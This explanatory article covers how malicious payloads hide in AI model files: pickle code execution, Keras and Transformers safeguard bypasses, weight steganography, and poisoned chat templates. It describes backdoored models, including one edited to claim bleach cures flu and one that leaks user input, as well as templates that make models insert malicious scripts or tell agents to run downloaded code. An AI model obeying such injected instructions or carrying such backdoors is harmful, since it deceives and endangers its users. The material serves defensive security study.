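# Hiding Malicious Payloads Inside Model Weights and Model Files

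## What a model file contains and where a payload can sit

A trained AI model is distributed as a file or a small folder of files, and an attacker can use those files to deliver a harmful program to whoever downloads them. Researchers have built such files in the laboratory for years, and criminals now upload them to public model-sharing sites. Most of a model file consists of plain numbers. Some model files contain only data and are as safe to open as a photograph, but others contain instructions that the user's computer follows. Even a file of pure numbers has room for data unrelated to the model.

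### Weights and the space they take up

The numbers in a model file are the model's weights, or parameters, which training adjusted in tiny steps until the model produced good output. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies them by a series of weight tables, and turns the result back into text. Models that run on a laptop have a few billion weights, and the largest have hundreds of billions or more.

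In the traditional 32-bit format, one bit of each weight holds the sign, eight set the scale (whether the number is around a thousand or around a thousandth) and 23 hold the digits. A model needs less precision than that to answer questions, so developers usually publish their weights in 16 bits. One common 16-bit layout keeps ten bits of digits, and another, bfloat16, keeps seven. People who run models at home often go further and *quantize* the weights, which means rounding each one to eight, four or fewer bits. A four-bit weight can take only sixteen values, which the software multiplies by a scale shared by a group of neighbouring weights.

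A model with 7 billion weights takes up 28 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight, 14 gigabytes at 16 bits and about 3.5 gigabytes at four bits. Flipping the last digit bit of a 32-bit weight changes its value by about one part in ten million, for example from 0.0173 to roughly 0.017300002, which makes no practical difference to the model's answers. Those last bits, one per weight, add up to 875 megabytes across the model, far more than a harmful program of a few megabytes needs. Changing the last bit has a larger effect in smaller formats. In a 16-bit weight with ten digit bits, it changes the value by about one part in 1,000 to 2,000, and in a four-bit weight it moves the value to the next of the sixteen levels.

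### Where the files come from

Most people who want such a model get it from a model hub, a public site where anyone can upload and download models. The main one is Hugging Face, which keeps each model's files in a folder called a repository. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned the whole site on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389 public model repositories. Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, reported 2.7 million in April. If the two counts measure the same thing, the hub gained more than half a million repositories in about seven months, though many repositories hold adapted or quantized copies of other people's models.

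Hugging Face runs the scanners that check models uploaded to its hub, so its owner decides what checks a stranger's file goes through before other people download it. That owner may soon be Nvidia. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced on 3 September that the company had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and promised to keep the platform open to every model builder. Huang said the community had more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies. The US Justice Department has since begun asking how the purchase would affect competition, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). As of 4 December, regulators had yet to clear the deal, and the companies still aimed to close in the first half of 2027, EconoTimes reported in *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close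 for Hugging Face Deal*.

### From download to first answer

A running model exists in the computer's memory as arrays of numbers, names for those arrays, settings, and links between them that have no meaning on another machine. Serialization turns these objects into a sequence of bytes for a file, and deserialization rebuilds them. Some formats begin the file with a short list of each array's name, shape, number format and starting byte, followed by the numbers. Safetensors, which Hugging Face introduced in 2022, works this way. Other formats store instructions that the software carries out to rebuild the objects. Python's general serialization format, pickle, does this, and since a pickle instruction can call any function, opening a pickle file amounts to running a program that the file's author wrote.

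The steps after the download depend on the format, but their order is much the same. The repository typically contains the weights, a settings file that gives the number and size of the model's layers, and a tokenizer, which is a table for cutting text into pieces and numbering them. It may also contain Python code. The loading software reads the settings, builds an empty network of the right shape, and fills it with weights from the file. The user can then type a question. A chat template, a small script that comes with the model, adds the markers and standing instructions that the model expects. The tokenizer turns the result into numbers, the model computes a likely next piece of text, and the software repeats that last step until the answer is complete.

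GGUF, the usual format for running language models on one's own computer, packs nearly all of this into one file. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, a 2026 paper on poisoned templates, describes the layout as a header with a format marker and some counts, then a table of settings that includes the tokenizer and the chat template, then the weights with their shapes and positions. The software has to read and set up all of it before it can process any prompt. In some formats, loading a file from a stranger also executes instructions that the stranger put in it.

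### Payload and trigger

A model file needs both a payload and a trigger to do harm. The payload is the harmful program or data that the attacker wants to deliver. The trigger is whatever unpacks the payload and runs it, which can be the loading software, other code on the machine, a person, or an AI agent with permission to run commands.

A payload does nothing without a trigger. If an administrator copied a weights file with a virus's bytes scattered through it onto a thousand computers, nothing would happen on any of them, because the loading software would treat those bytes as slightly odd weights. A trigger may not need a payload in the file. In one set of malicious models that Düzgün found, the chat template contained instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script. That script was the payload, and it was hosted elsewhere on the internet.

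The larger campaign in the same scan stored the payload and the instructions for running it in separate parts of the same file. The attacker put a Windows program at the end of GGUF files, and days later changed the chat templates so that the model asked its user to run the command that started the program. A search of the original upload for suspicious instructions would have found none, although the payload was already there. Claims about hidden malware often blur this distinction. For example, "Researchers hid malware in a neural network" may mean that the network ran the malware, or only that it carried the bytes.

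### Four hiding places

A payload can sit in instructions that the loading software executes, in code or templates that ship beside the weights, in bytes that no software reads, or in the values of the weights themselves.

Pickle files are a clear example of files containing instructions that the loader executes. Suppose a saved model contains a few thousand instructions that rebuild arrays and, somewhere among them, one that starts an attacker's program. The loader executes that instruction along with the others. Loading the model is enough to trigger the payload, and the user may well end up with a working model and no sign that anything else happened.

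Uploaders can have a legitimate reason to include code beside the weights. When a model uses a design that the standard loading library lacks, the uploader can supply a Python file that defines it, and the user's machine runs that file during loading. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) covers this practice and developers' concerns about it. A malicious uploader could add code to the same file that copies the user's passwords. Chat templates are more limited. The programs that run GGUF models mostly render the template in a restricted engine, so it cannot reach the operating system directly, but it can add text to the conversation that the model reads and the user never sees. Models in other formats can carry the same kind of payload in their templates, which are usually stored in a separate file.

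A payload can sit in bytes that the loader never reads. A GGUF file's header gives the position and size of every array, and the loader reads only those ranges. If the file continues past the last array, common software ignores the extra bytes, and the model loads and answers as usual. An attacker can put a complete program there, as in the campaign above. The safetensors loader prevents this by rejecting any file whose declared arrays do not fill it exactly.

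The remaining place for a payload is the weights themselves. The 2021 paper *EvilModel* is the standard example of hiding a program in their least significant bits, a form of steganography, which hides data inside other data so that nobody notices it. Such a payload passes the safetensors rule because the file has the right length and every array is where the header puts it. However, *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025), which is about attacks through pickle, points out that payloads in the weights need a dedicated decoder to activate them, whereas code in a pickle file runs as soon as the software loads it. Somebody has to get that decoder onto the machine and start it, and an attacker who can do that has already accomplished most of the attack without using the weights.

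Where a payload sits involves a rough trade-off between running by itself and avoiding detection. A payload that runs by itself must consist of instructions, which a scanner can search for, whereas one that looks like ordinary weights is much harder to spot but needs outside help to do anything.

### Backdoors, bugs and watermarks

People use "malicious model" for at least two other problems, and hidden data in a model is not always malicious.

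A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone trained or edited into the model itself. In the best-known early example, BadNets, Gu and colleagues trained a road-sign classifier to read a stop sign as a speed limit whenever the sign had a particular sticker on it. Such a model contains no hidden program, because the bad output is part of what the model learned. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) extends the idea to an AI agent whose weights make it leak data covertly. It argues that safe formats and scanners cannot help, because a conditional behaviour in the weights looks like any other capability until something triggers it. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it holds for the scanners that hubs run today, which search files for code. Overwriting the least significant bits of every weight destroys a program hidden there and barely changes the model. A backdoor would most likely survive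 this, because it depends on the weights as a whole, as the model's useful abilities do.

A bug in the loading software is a programming mistake. For example, a file might declare an array of impossible size and make a loader that doesn't check the size write past the end of its memory, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control of the machine. Pickle's ability to call any function, by contrast, is part of the format. Developers can fix a loader bug with an update, but pickle remains dangerous for as long as people load pickle files without restrictions. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) reports two tests for loader bugs in software that handles GGUF files. The first used deliberately malformed files from four model families, and the second was a 24-hour automated campaign that mutated valid files and watched for crashes and memory errors. The software rejected every malformed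 file before setting up a model, and the campaign produced no crashes. As the paper notes, one day of testing cannot rule out such bugs, but the result suggests that any that exist are not easy to find. A loader bug can also serve as the trigger for a payload.

A developer who fears theft can embed a short identifying pattern, called a watermark, in a model's weights and later use it to show that a copy came from the original. An attacker can hide a payload by the same method, even changing the same bits. The two differ in what the hidden data is and whether anything will ever run it, so a statistical test that detects hidden data does not by itself show that a model contains malware.

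A poisoned chat template does not fit neatly into any of these categories. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* calls it a backdoor, and it looks like one to the user, because the model behaves normally until a certain phrase appears and then misbehaves. But the attacker changes only the template, a piece of text in the file's settings, which requires ordinary file-editing tools and no access to the training process. Replacing the template with a clean one removes the behaviour without changing any weights, so by that test the poisoned template belongs with payloads hidden in files. The classification matters in practice because a person or a scanner can read a template but has no comparable way to read a backdoor in the weights.

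The payload in a poisoned template is unusual because it is a sentence rather than a program. It does nothing until a model processes and follows it, and even then it often has an effect only if a user or an agent acts on the model's reply. Somebody who cares mainly about what the victim experiences could reasonably classify it as a backdoor. The word "trigger" adds to the confusion because in the backdoor literature it means the phrase or sticker that sets off the bad behaviour, whereas for a hidden payload it means whatever gets the payload to run. Both meanings apply to a poisoned template that waits for a phrase.

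## Model files that run code when opened

Load-time code execution means that loading a model runs code chosen by the file's author on the user's machine. A malicious pickle file can do this as soon as it is opened, whereas a poisoned chat template works only if a model reads it and, usually, someone acts on the reply.

When a pickle file is loaded, it can run any function installed on the user's machine, with inputs chosen by the file's author. Opening a photo also runs code, but the photographer controls only which pixels the viewer draws. Because loading is enough to run the pickle author's code, someone who opens a model only to count its layers is as exposed as someone who talks to it all day. The code gets the same permissions as the program that loaded the model, so on an ordinary laptop it can read any documents and saved passwords the user can read.

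The definition also covers attacks that exploit a bug in the loading software, but pickle and some Keras and TensorFlow formats allow files to run code by design.

### Why a pickle is a program

Suppose a Python program has created a "Classifier" object that contains a name, a date and some arrays. JSON, a common text format for data, can store the name, the date and the numbers, but it has no way to represent the Classifier itself. A format that can save any object has to store instructions for rebuilding it, such as finding the class by name, creating an empty Classifier and putting the values into it. A pickle is a list of such instructions. Python includes a small interpreter, the pickle machine, which follows the list, keeps the partly built objects on a stack and returns whatever is on top at the end.

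*Never a dill moment* (2021), a study of pickle in machine learning by the security company Trail of Bits, lists the pickle machine's limits. It cannot loop, branch or even add two numbers, and a pickle cannot rewrite its own instructions while it runs. But one kind of instruction fetches a function or class from any Python library on the computer, and another calls it with arguments from the file. Python has functions that run operating-system commands, so a pickle can use them to do what the machine cannot do itself. Fetching alone carries some risk, because Python runs a library's start-up code when it first imports the library.

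According to Python's *pickle* manual page, a pickle file stores functions and classes by name only, so the user's machine must already have their code. Python's developers did this so that a programmer can fix a bug in a class and still open objects saved before the fix. It also means that an attack can be very small. Two malicious PyTorch files analysed in *From .pth to p0wned*, by the security company Rapid7, were 495 bytes each, because each needed little more than a function's name and a command that downloaded the rest.

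Harmless models also call functions, to rebuild their arrays. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the loading of one malicious model and recorded 258 steps, only two of which were related to the attack. A function call therefore doesn't prove that a model is malicious, and somebody has to judge whether the call belongs there.

The pickle format has no official specification. As Applegate and Kellas point out, Python's own software determines what a pickle does, and Python ships three separate readers, which sometimes handle the same file differently.

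### Why Python's designers allowed it

Up to version 2.2, Python had a safety check that refused to call a function from a pickle unless a programmer had marked it as safe. Python's *Security* documentation at the time still warned against opening pickles from dubious sources, and suggested that programmers write their own loaders to control which functions get called.

In January 2003 Guido van Rossum, who created Python, told its developers' mailing list that he wanted to drop the marking system. He wrote in *new features for 2.3?* (van Rossum, 2003) that he had not written pickling "with safety in mind" and doubted that anyone had looked seriously for security holes in it. He thought some holes might be accidental and others might be impossible to close without redesigning pickle. One correspondent ran a web toolkit that accepted pickles over a network and used a hook to allow only trusted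 classes. Van Rossum kept the hook but would not vouch for its safety without an audit. Programmers can still use a descendant of it to restrict what a pickle may call.

The formal proposal, *PEP 307*, followed within weeks. In it, van Rossum and Peters (2003) argued that the check gave "a false sense of security", since nobody had done the audit needed to justify it and known bugs made it easy to bypass. They thought people were better off knowing a protocol was insecure than trusting one whose implementation nobody had checked thoroughly. Python 2.3 replaced all the checks with a warning. The developers gave a second reason in a comment in Python's source code: no use for untrusted pickles existed that would justify a security analysis.

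That was a fair judgement in 2003, when a pickle mostly held a program's own data and the person opening the file had usually written it. Model hubs later created the missing use. They also made the warning less effective, because it appears in a manual for programmers, and many people who download a model never call pickle themselves and may not know that their software does.

### How PyTorch came to save models this way

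PyTorch, the library that most developers use to build neural networks, grew out of Torch, an older library for the programming language Lua. Torch had a custom file format, which PyTorch replaced with pickle. In an early forum thread, *Is new serialization format documented?*, a PyTorch developer explained that pickle gave PyTorch a robust way to save objects that followed Python's conventions, but allowed less control over the format and produced files that Lua could not read. Pickle also already existed and could save any structure a researcher devised, and PyTorch's developers did not have to maintain it.

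PyTorch still saves this way by default. According to PyTorch's *Serialization semantics* (2026), each file saved since version 1.6 has been a ZIP archive containing a pickle and a separate file of raw bytes for each block of numbers. For a model with billions of weights, nearly all of the archive is raw numbers that cannot do anything by themselves. The pickle is usually a tiny part of the archive, and records each array's name and shape and where its numbers are.

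PyTorch's developers recommend saving only a model's table of named weights, without the Python objects around it. This makes files more portable, but PyTorch also saves this table with pickle, so a file meant to contain only weights can still contain a call to any function. Since version 2.6, PyTorch's loader has by default accepted only approved operations, which blocks simple attacks. Some libraries turn this restriction off. Flair, a text-analysis library, did so because its own models would not load otherwise. In February 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported this as a vulnerability, and the entry appears alongside HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025).

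### From warning to demonstration

Security researchers have publicised the danger of loading untrusted pickles since 2011, but machine learning practitioners paid little attention until Trail of Bits published its study in March 2021. The company's researchers inspected the popular libraries and found none that restricted what a pickle could call. To demonstrate the risk, they altered an existing PyTorch model so that loading it listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server.

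They also released Fickling, a tool that uses its own version of the pickle machine to trace a pickle's instructions without executing them, then prints an equivalent, readable Python program. It can flag suspicious calls. When it finds none, it still warns that the file may be unsafe and should not be opened if it comes from an untrusted source. Fickling can also insert code into an existing pickle, which is how the researchers built their demonstration. This makes the tool useful to attackers too, though the weakness was public long before its release.

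Trail of Bits wrote to PyTorch's maintainers on 25 January 2021. The maintainers replied two days later that they would consider adding warnings. They vetted models on PyTorch Hub, the project's own listing, for quality and usefulness, but did not carefully audit the code for security or check publishers' identities, and they held users responsible for deciding whom to trust. Trail of Bits called this insufficient. PyTorch's current security policy, *SECURITY.md*, has a bold heading that reads "Pytorch models are programs", and the project does not treat the risks described under it as vulnerabilities in PyTorch.

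By December 2022, malicious model files had appeared outside research labs. HiddenLayer's *Pickle Files* (2022) describes three pickle files on public repositories that installed Cobalt Strike, Metasploit and Mythic, toolkits for controlling other people's computers.

All of these attacks target the computer. *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (Trail of Bits, June 2024) introduced Sleepy Pickle, a technique in which a pickle file targets the model instead. The attacker doesn't know what machine the code will run on, and firewalls or restricted accounts may limit what it can do there. But the code can always reach the model, because the same process is loading it. It can change some of the weights in memory or replace the functions that pass text into and out of the model.

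The researchers gave three demonstrations. In the first, they used a published method for editing single facts in a language model to make GPT-2-XL, an older OpenAI model, say that drinking bleach cures flu, while leaving its other knowledge intact. The change added less than 0.1% to the size of the pickle file and applied only if the computer was in a certain time zone. In the second, the altered model recorded what its users typed and returned all of it to anyone who submitted a document containing a secret word. The stolen text left through the application's normal answers, so the attacker needed no separate connection. In the third, a summariser added malicious links to its summaries.

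Sleepy Pickle is partly a hidden program and partly a backdoor. The file holds clean weights and a program, and the backdoor exists only in memory, after loading. Someone who compared the stored weights with the original model's would find no difference. Trail of Bits lists as an advantage that no trace of the exploit stays on the disk. That seems too strong if the victim keeps the download. The disk has no copy of the altered model, but it still has the pickle with the extra code, which anyone who inspects the pickle's instructions can find.

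### Keras and TensorFlow

Pickle is the most permissive of the common formats, but others can also run code when opened. In *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) reviewed the official documentation of the five machine-learning frameworks that ranked most popular in a 2022 survey: TensorFlow, Keras, PyTorch, scikit-learn and XGBoost. Each has at least one documented way of saving a model that lets the file run arbitrary code by design. XGBoost, which builds decision trees, normally saves models as plain data, but its developers recommend pickle for users who also need to keep the training settings.

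Keras is a simpler interface for building networks, closely tied to Google's TensorFlow. A Keras model is a stack of layers, and one type, the Lambda layer, wraps a small Python function written by the developer. Saving the model stores that function's compiled code in the file. This is more direct than pickle, because the file contains the developer's own code and not just the names of functions the user already has.

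Since version 2.13, Keras has had a "safe mode", on by default, that refuses to load Lambda layers from the current file format. In April 2024 the CERT Coordination Center published an advisory about older versions that lacked it, *Keras 2 Lambda Layers Allow Arbitrary Code Injection in TensorFlow Models*. Google regarded the behaviour as documented and so not a vulnerability. CERT published anyway, to get people to update. Its staff doubted that newcomers to machine learning understood the risk they were accepting. The behaviour was documented, but CERT's doubt was probably justified, because somebody who loads a model with a trusted library may well assume that only the library's own code will run and that the model will only compute a prediction.

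In 2025, Digregorio and colleagues found three ways to bypass Keras's safe mode. The first worked because the loader did too little to restrict which functions a model's settings could name. After Keras's developers fixed that, the researchers found the second, which bypassed the fix by misusing functions inside Keras itself. The third used an older file type, for which the loader ignored safe mode without telling the user. The researchers also found three flaws in Skops, a Hugging Face library that offers a safer way to save scikit-learn models. All six flaws let a file run arbitrary code while it loaded, and the developers have patched them.

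Whether a model file can run code depends on what the loading software does with its contents, not just on its type. Keras files, for example, are mostly JSON, which people usually think of as inert data. If the loader reads a name from the JSON, finds the function with that name and calls it, the JSON is effectively a list of instructions.

When Digregorio and colleagues reported the third flaw, Google's security team declined to fix it, saying that it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary and that this was "maybe a poor name". Van Rossum and Peters had said something similar about pickle's check in 2003. The Keras team, however, accepted the report and extended safe mode to the older format. One group at Google therefore maintains a protection that another advises users not to rely on. The name still has an effect, since security-minded wording in the documentation led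 practitioners in the researchers' survey to trust these settings.

HiddenLayer disclosed another flaw in Keras on 17 October 2025. *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), a record from the Spanish cybersecurity agency INCIBE, describes one from April 2026 that let a Keras file point to an attacker's TensorFlow model stored outside it, which Keras would load even with safe mode on. In July 2026 researchers disclosed that Keras sometimes treated safe mode as switched off when nobody had set it, according to Corgea's *CVE-2026-12481*, and version 3.15 fixed this. Updating Keras removes each of these bugs, but a run of bypasses in under two years suggests that a loader that rebuilds whole Python objects is hard to secure, even when its developers are trying.

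TensorFlow's own format, SavedModel, instead stores the network as a graph of operations with numbers flowing between them. Most operations are arithmetic, but a few read and write files. TensorFlow's developers state in their security policy that models are programs, and tell users to assume that an untrusted saved graph can run arbitrary code. HiddenLayer's *Models are code* extended the warning about PyTorch files to SavedModel and the older Keras format.

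A malicious pickle runs its code when the file is opened, whereas an operation in a SavedModel graph normally runs when data passes through it. The security company Palo Alto Networks describes the danger in *PAIT TF 301* as code that runs when someone uses the model to make a prediction. The April 2026 Keras flaw also took effect at that point. Strictly, this is not load-time code execution. Most people use a model within seconds of opening it, but the difference matters to someone who opens a file only to inspect or convert it, which would trigger a hostile pickle but not a hostile graph operation.

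TensorFlow also has checkpoint files, which hold only the values of a model's variables and contain no instructions. The developers warn about these too. If the user's own program takes a text value from a checkpoint and uses it as a file path, an attacker who changes that value can change which file the program reads or overwrites. This falls outside the definition because the harm comes from the user's own code acting on the attacker's data. The remedy is to treat values from a stranger's file with suspicion.

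### How many models still use pickle

*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), which also presents a restricted loader, has the most thorough count of pickle files on Hugging Face. It covers repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month, measured at ten points over about two years. In the last measurement, in March 2025, 44.9% of 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. The paper gives the share with only pickle files as 21%, but it also reports 4,553 such repositories, which would be 27% of the total. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 came only as pickles. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel together had more than 500 pickle-only models.

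Downloads of repositories with pickle files rose from 500 million a month to 2.1 billion over the same two years, as Applegate and Kellas reported in their later paper. About 1.7 billion of the 2.1 billion went to repositories that also had a copy of the model in safetensors, so many of those users may never have opened the pickle. The remaining 400 million or so matter more, because pickle was the only choice in those repositories. Part of the rise also reflects the growth of the hub, since the number of repositories above the 1,000-download threshold went from 2,296 to 16,661.

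A newer count suggests the opposite. Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, again with more than 1,000 monthly downloads, and found pickle files in 929 of them (9.3%). Those repositories held 9,544 pickle files, and the most popular repository, from OpenAI, had 7.2 million downloads a month.

The two figures cover different sets of repositories, so they don't show a fall from 45% to 9%. The March 2025 count included popular repositories of any age, while the new one leaves out those created before July 2025, which hold most of the old pickles. The methods also differ a little. Kellas and colleagues went by file extensions, whereas Qin and colleagues tested the doubtful files and ruled out 580 that did not need pickle. Those were about 6% of the files they suspected, probably too few to explain much of the gap. Most likely, people who publish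 new models have mostly moved to safer formats while the older pickles stay online. If those older repositories have changed little, the share among all popular models today is between the two figures.

Old pickle files remain partly because each owner has to decide to replace them. Hugging Face has a tool that converts a model to safetensors and sends the owner a request to accept the new file. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that 83.5% of these requests were still waiting to be merged. Owners who do convert their models often keep the pickle file so that older software can still load them. People also keep using pickles out of habit, since PyTorch still saves in that format by default.

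### A file that fails to load

The definition needs one correction, because a pickle can run an attacker's code even if the file fails to load. Pickle is a streaming format, so Python's loader can start building an object while the rest of the file is still arriving over the network. It carries out each instruction as it reads it, without checking the whole file first. If an attacker's function call is followed by invalid bytes, the loader makes the call before it reaches those bytes and stops with an error.

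The user now has an error message instead of a model and will probably assume that the download was damaged, but the attacker's program has already run. The definition should cover any code chosen by the file's author that runs because software began to load the file, even if loading fails. Read literally, "because the user loaded the model" would exclude real attacks, since the malicious uploads to Hugging Face that researchers named nullifAI used broken pickles of this kind.

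In the tests of GGUF software described earlier, the loader rejected every malformed file before it set up a model. Fickling can also examine a pickle's instructions without executing them. Python's standard pickle loader, however, executes instructions as it reads them, so when it reaches a broken part of the file, it has already executed everything before it. Malicious code may therefore have run even if an untrusted pickle fails to open with an error, and the user should treat the machine as though the file had opened normally.

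## Code and instructions shipped beside the weights

A model that doesn't use pickle can still bring untrusted code onto the machine. Some models come with Python files that the loading software runs, and chat models come with a template that adds text to every conversation. Both have legitimate uses.

### Why a model needs its own Python

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading language models, contains the code for common designs. Researchers who invent something new, such as a different way of encoding word order, can put the missing code in a Python file in the model's repository. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* that without such files every user would have to rebuild the design by hand.

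The files run with the same permissions as code in a pickle, and none of the five hubs in the study fully isolates them from the rest of the computer.

Hugging Face's libraries have a setting, trust_remote_code, that lets them run the Python in a model's repository. It is off by default. While it is off, the library is supposed to use only its own code, so a model that needs an extra file will not load. *FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) reproduces the resulting error message from Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio. The message names the Python file, links to it so that the user can inspect it, and explains how to turn the setting on.

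That warning is fair, but it also shows someone with a broken script exactly what to add to make it work. Reading the file first takes time and some skill, and the model runs equally well without this check.

Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online posts, bug reports and code changes about the setting and its PyTorch equivalent. Many developers thought the setting only let the library read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with choosing a model version. Some refused to use it, and some benchmark organisers banned it. The two researchers who selected the posts agreed only moderately on which were relevant, so the study is better evidence that these misunderstandings exist than of how common they are.

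Sometimes another program makes this choice for the user. The training script in InstructLab, a tool for customising language models, always turned the setting on, according to CraftedSignal's *InstructLab Arbitrary Code Execution via Malicious HuggingFace Model* (2026). Rapid7's *CVE-2026-58116* describes the same fault in LLaMA-Factory, a similar tool. In Axolotl, a third such tool, one part of the program left the setting blank instead of off, which disabled the check. OSV's *CVE-2026-86169* (2026) lists 0.19.0 as the first version without the fault.

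### How many repositories include code

Siddiq and colleagues started with 15 model hubs and kept the five whose full listings they could retrieve and whose models load through standard calls that can run custom code. They counted a repository if it had a "custom code" tag or contained a Python file with one of the names that loading libraries look for. They included everything from OpenMMLab, a small curated collection of mostly vision models with its own loading library.

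| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Share | Checks on uploads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.74% | Automated scanning |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.20% | None documented |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.65% | No automated scanning documented |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% | No automated checks documented |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% | Review by maintainers |

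The total is about 46,000 repositories. The monthly number of new ones on Hugging Face peaked at 4,898 in April 2025, which Siddiq and colleagues link to the releases of Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 that month.

Each repository counts equally in these shares, however many users it has, so they do not measure how often people run such code. They may also include models that no longer need their Python files because Transformers has since added support for their architectures.

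The researchers then found that 67,009 of the 128,487 Python files could run during loading, and scanned those with four tools. On Hugging Face, each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code, but most of the findings were trivial. About 78% of those from Bandit, which looks for insecure habits in Python code, were "assert" statements, which programmers commonly use to stop a program when something is wrong. YARA searches for known malware signatures, and 83% of its matches were for a 3D visualisation file format. The results from Semgrep, which matches risky code patterns, were more worrying. About 65% of the weaknesses it classified were unsafe deserialization, the family of problems that includes pickle.

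The study found plenty of careless code but no clear evidence of malware. This is only mildly reassuring, because the tools detect bad coding habits and known malware signatures, and new malware may have neither.

### Is the setting a firm boundary?

Security advice about Hugging Face models is often just to leave `trust_remote_code` off. Yotam Perkal, director of security research at Pluto Security, told SiliconANGLE (2026) that organisations had spent years building policies on the assumption that this makes loading safe. In 2026 Pluto and others found several ways that loading a model could be unsafe even with the setting off.

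The best-documented case is CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Transformers. The library can speed up a model by fetching packages of optimised code, called kernels, from the hub. In versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, a malicious model's settings file could choose one of these packages, and loading the model would download and run it without warning, even with trust_remote_code off. The flaw affected only people who had installed an optional add-on for kernels.

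According to Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection*, the company reported the flaw on 23 February 2026, and Hugging Face released a fix in version 5.3.0 on 4 March. The fix stops settings files from selecting a kernel in this way, and the library now loads kernels from outside Hugging Face's official kernel collection only if the user has turned on trust_remote_code. Pluto considers the first change too narrow, because the library still copies every value from a stranger's settings file except two that it now blocks by name. A list of permitted values would be safer, since the developers would not have to foresee every dangerous one.

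Pluto counted 232 million downloads of vulnerable versions over about six months. The number of exposed users was probably far smaller, since the kernels add-on had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. Neither figure is a number of users, because automated systems download the same package many times. Pluto argues that the add-on concentrated the risk rather than reducing it, because companies running models on powerful hardware are the most likely to have it installed. The download figures suggest that the add-on both reduced the risk and concentrated it.

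The fix took nine days, but most users had little reason to install it quickly. The release notes mentioned an unspecified "security vulnerability" among routine changes. The public record, OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), did not appear until 24 May, and press coverage followed in June. Fixed versions overtook vulnerable ones in weekly downloads on 5 April, but nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of the weekly total. The OSV record lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected, but Pluto traced the vulnerable code to 4.56.0.

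Diffusers checked trust_remote_code when it downloaded a model, but it chose and ran any custom code in a later step. If that step found code the check had missed, the code ran without the user's agreement. Loading a model already saved on the computer could skip the download step and therefore the check.

Zaban and Shani of Zafran Labs reported two flaws of this kind to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. A GitHub user separately reported three variants, and GitLab Advisory Database's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) traces them to the same cause. Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 30 April, moved the check to the point where the library loads the code. Zafran published the details on 27 July, when Diffusers had about 7 million downloads a month.

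Zaban and Shani also found a weakness that affects people who turn the setting on. Transformers sometimes fetches a newer version of a repository's Python file than the one it started with. It prints a warning but runs the new code anyway, so someone who read the file beforehand may end up running code they never saw. Pinning the code to one exact revision avoids this.

Other software has had similar faults. NVD's *CVE-2026-5241* describes a flaw in Transformers 5.2.0 in which the settings file for one type of model could override the user's choice. In vLLM, a program for serving language models, the code for two models turned trust_remote_code on even if the user had explicitly turned it off. The Nixpkgs security tracker's *NIXPKGS-2026-0798* lists the affected versions as 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.18.0. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-4944* calls this an incomplete fix for two earlier flaws.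 CERT/CC's *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk* (2026) describes a milder case, in which Transformers versions 4.49.0 to 5.8.1 could save a repository's Python file to the user's disk before asking for consent, though they did not run it without permission.

The setting works only where a programmer has written a check for it, so every feature that can fetch code needs one, and a single missing check is enough to let a malicious model through. Keras's safe mode failed repeatedly for much the same reason.

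Leaving trust_remote_code off is still sensible, because an up-to-date library will then refuse to run a malicious Python file in the model's repository, which is the obvious attack. But the setting's record in 2026 is too poor to rely on it alone. Pluto recommends loading models in an isolated environment without access to passwords or the wider network, which limits the damage if a check fails.

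### Instructions for the model

Chat templates can be dangerous even without a software flaw, and trust_remote_code does not control them. Most are written in Jinja2, a language with the conditions and loops that templates need, for example to include tool descriptions only when the model has tools to use.

An attacker can use the same features to add a system instruction whenever the user's message contains a certain phrase. System instructions normally come from whoever set up the application, and developers train chat models to treat them as authoritative, so the model will usually follow the added instruction.

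In 2024 a security researcher found that llama-cpp-python, a program for running GGUF models, let templates run arbitrary Python code. Its developers fixed the flaw, but the fix does not stop a poisoned template that works only by producing text, which every template has to do.

Fogel (2025), in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, demonstrated the attack for the security company Pillar. Fogel's group altered the template of Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and left its weights alone. The model answered ordinary questions normally, but when someone asked for a web page, it added a malicious script to the code. Fogel considers models that use tools or process images the most likely targets because they often need an unusual template. For simpler models, the software often supplies its own template and ignores the one in the file.

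Pillar reported the problem in June 2025. Hugging Face decided it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, which makes a desktop program for running models, replied that users were responsible for downloading models they trusted. Both had a point, since their software worked as designed. But each GGUF file carries its own template, and Hugging Face's site showed only the one from the first GGUF file in a repository. A careful user could read a clean template on the site and then download a file with a different one.

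### Eighteen models and four engines

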